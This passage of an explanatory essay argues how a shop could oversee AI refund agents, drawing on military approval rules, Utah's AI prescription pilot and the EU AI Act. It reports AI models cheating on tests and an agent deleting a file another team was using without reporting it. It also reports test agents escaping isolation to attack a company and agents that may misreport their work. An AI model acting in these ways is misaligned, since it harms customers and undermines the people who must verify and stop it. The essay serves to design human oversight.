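A shop that changed supplier to save money could make the last of these replacements in an afternoon and get a model that cheated 23 times as often as the old one in the tests. Even switching between models in the Gemini 4 family could more than double the rate of cheating.

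The scenarios did not involve refund claims, so 18.6% is not an estimate of how many refunds would go wrong. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to show that it cheats more than GPT-6.2 Astra in general. But the gap between 0.8% and 18.6% is large enough to show that a clean record with one model is poor evidence about another.

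The shop also cannot assume that a newer model is safer. AISI measured cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability, and that researchers blamed training methods.

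A model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions. A shop facing fraudsters might care more about that resistance. Even a replacement that scores better on every test might send its supervisors more requests for help than they can handle.

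The approval should therefore name the model version. A new version wouldn't always need to go through the whole process again, since the legal review might hardly change. The shop could first have the new model propose decisions while the old one still made them, then run two of the 50 agents on the new model. Together, those two would settle 24 claims an hour and reach 3,000 claims in about 16 working days.

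### Utah's move from approval to sampling

Utah has tried a similar sequence with prescriptions. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider had already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the supervision into three phases:

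1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The pilot starts with per-action approval and moves to mainly system-level control. The AI may renew only listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and can't change the treatment. It must pass a case to a physician when information conflicts or the case looks too complex, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The system logs every decision point. Doctronic reports monthly on how often physicians agreed with the AI, and either side can end the 12-month agreement at any time.

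By the 3/*n* rule, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 250 patients without an error, and about 0.24% after 1,250. This calculation treats all renewals as alike, but the list includes both cough medicine and apixaban, a blood thinner. If most of the first 250 patients took blood-pressure pills, their renewals would be weak evidence about apixaban. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the 250 as a count for each class of drug. That would be a better rule than the draft's, which counts patients across the whole programme.

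The phases end after a set number of patients, not after the AI has met a standard. Under the draft, Doctronic measures how often physicians agree with the AI, but the description of the phases sets no rate that the AI must reach before physicians stop checking everything. It also includes no restart of the patient count when the AI changes, although Doctronic promises regular updates.

The shop shouldn't copy Utah's numbers. Its fleet would get through 250 claims in 25 minutes and the next 1,000 in under two hours, long before any customer had complained. Each phase should last for a minimum time as well as a minimum number of claims.

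Sampling also finds problems slowly. Suppose the fleet makes one error in 1,000 claims, and people check a random 5% of each day's 4,800. Their sample has a 21% chance of including at least one error on a given day, and a 99.5% chance over a month of 22 working days. The fleet would make about 106 errors in that month. That delay is acceptable for small refunds, but not for an action that can ruin somebody the first time it goes wrong.

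The dispute over the pilot was partly about who should have had a say before it started. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that the state had no financial interest in the outcome.

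The directive does better on this point, at least on paper, because officials get advice from testers and lawyers before approving a weapon. The shop could likewise consult its fraud investigators and complaints staff before the fleet starts work.

### Where the analogy fails

Refunds suit the directive's approach unusually well, because people can describe the task and its limits in a few lines. Many agents have broader jobs. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A limit on where the agent could work wouldn't have prevented this, since the file was in the store it was assigned to clear. The shop could hardly list every unacceptable way to "reduce our costs", so for an assignment like that it would have to restrict the agent's tools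 or divide the work into narrower assignments.

Models also change much faster than weapons. Gray Swan's tracker includes reports on five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A review by three senior officials, designed for programmes that last years, can't keep up. The shop could automate much of its testing, but its staff would still have to decide whether the old tests suited the new model. Or it could skip most releases, but then its fleet would sometimes run on an older model with known faults.

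Unlike military officials, the shop's approvers may profit personally from approving the fleet. If it replaces 40 employees, the head of customer service has a smaller budget to defend and might also get a bonus. Military officials have their own reasons to approve a weapon, including pressure from commanders who want it, but they don't earn a share of the savings. Utah's state officials had less of a conflict of interest than the shop's managers, though officials whose job is to grant exemptions may still want their pilot programs to succeed. The shop could reduce the problem by giving a veto to somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the fleet.

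Armed forces also have a chain of command, so an officer who uses a weapon in an unapproved way disobeys an order and may face punishment. The shop can discipline its own staff, but not the developer that trained the model or the payment company that moves the money. It also relies on its supplier for much of what it knows about the model. A contract could at least require the supplier to announce changes beforehand and keep the old version available while the shop tests the new one.

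Independent testing is weak in both the military and civilian businesses. The Pentagon has halved the office that checks the services' trials, and an ordinary shop has never had such an office. Outside organisations mostly test models, not a particular firm's fleet with its own tools, limits and shared notes. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Utah announced in October 2026 that it would work with third-party evaluators as it added clinical pilots, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*. A small shop probably couldn't afford a third-party evaluator, but several shops using the same refund software could share the cost.

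### What the shop can do that an army can't

Unlike a munition strike, many of the shop's mistakes can be undone. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop can pay it the next day and apologize. Wrong payments are harder to recover, particularly from a fraudster, but the shop could hold each payment for 24 hours and cancel the suspicious ones. The delay would make an otherwise irreversible action reversible, with little downside.

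Most reported mishaps with agents seem recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. It rates 79% as causing negligible or minor harm and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. These percentages are rough because nobody verified the reports and an AI model assigned the ratings. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than a misplaced file, so the collection might look worse than ordinary use.

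Logging is also easier for the shop than for a military using autonomous weapons. The shop can record every message, lookup and payment, and rerun an old claim to see how a new model would handle it. A munition destroys itself when it attacks, and jamming may have cut off its reports. The shop should take its records from the payment and order systems, though, because an agent that cheats may also write a misleading account of what it did.

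Stopping the fleet also does little harm. If the shop switches it off for an hour, 600 customers wait, whereas people may die if a Patriot crew switches off its battery during a missile attack. A supervisor at the shop can therefore stop the fleet first and investigate afterwards, even on weak evidence. Managers should tell supervisors that nobody will blame them for a false alarm, because otherwise supervisors will still hesitate.

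But the switch has to work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, the test design required about 1,200 agents to stay isolated, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Those agents were skilled at hacking and were working on a hacking task, so a refund fleet is much less likely to do anything similar. Even so, the shop shouldn't rely on telling its agents to stop. It should be able to use a system they can't reach to cut off their access to payments and customer records.

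### Actions that still need a person

These advantages cover most of the fleet's work but not all of it. A person should still approve each of the following:

- a payment to a bank account that the customer hasn't used before
- the permanent deletion of a customer's account or records
- a report to the police or a credit agency that accuses a customer of fraud
- a message to thousands of customers at once
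- any change to the fleet's own limits, permissions or logs

The first four items are hard to undo and should be rare. A customer with a false fraud report on file may lose a loan before anyone corrects the report. The last item is on the list because the other safeguards depend on it. If an agent could raise its own $100 limit, the estimate of $480 a day would no longer hold.

The list has to stay short enough for people to read each request properly. If reviewers fall behind, the shop should slow the fleet down or hire more reviewers, not give each request less time. The shop should also ask whether the agents need a given power at all. Utah's pilot excludes controlled substances completely, so a tired physician can't carelessly approve a request for one. Similarly, a refund agent doesn't need access to payroll, and the simplest safeguard is not to grant it.

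European law similarly combines system-level control and per-action approval. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The right amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which resembles the directive's "appropriate levels". Unlike the directive, the act is a law that binds private firms, and it exempts systems used only for military purposes. A refund fleet would probably fall outside Article 14, since high-risk uses include areas such as recruitment and credit scoring.

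The act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A firm that may be subject to Article 14 needs to check whether the delay has become law.

Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Adding a second reviewer is useful for the shop's most serious decisions, provided neither reviewer sees the other's answer first.
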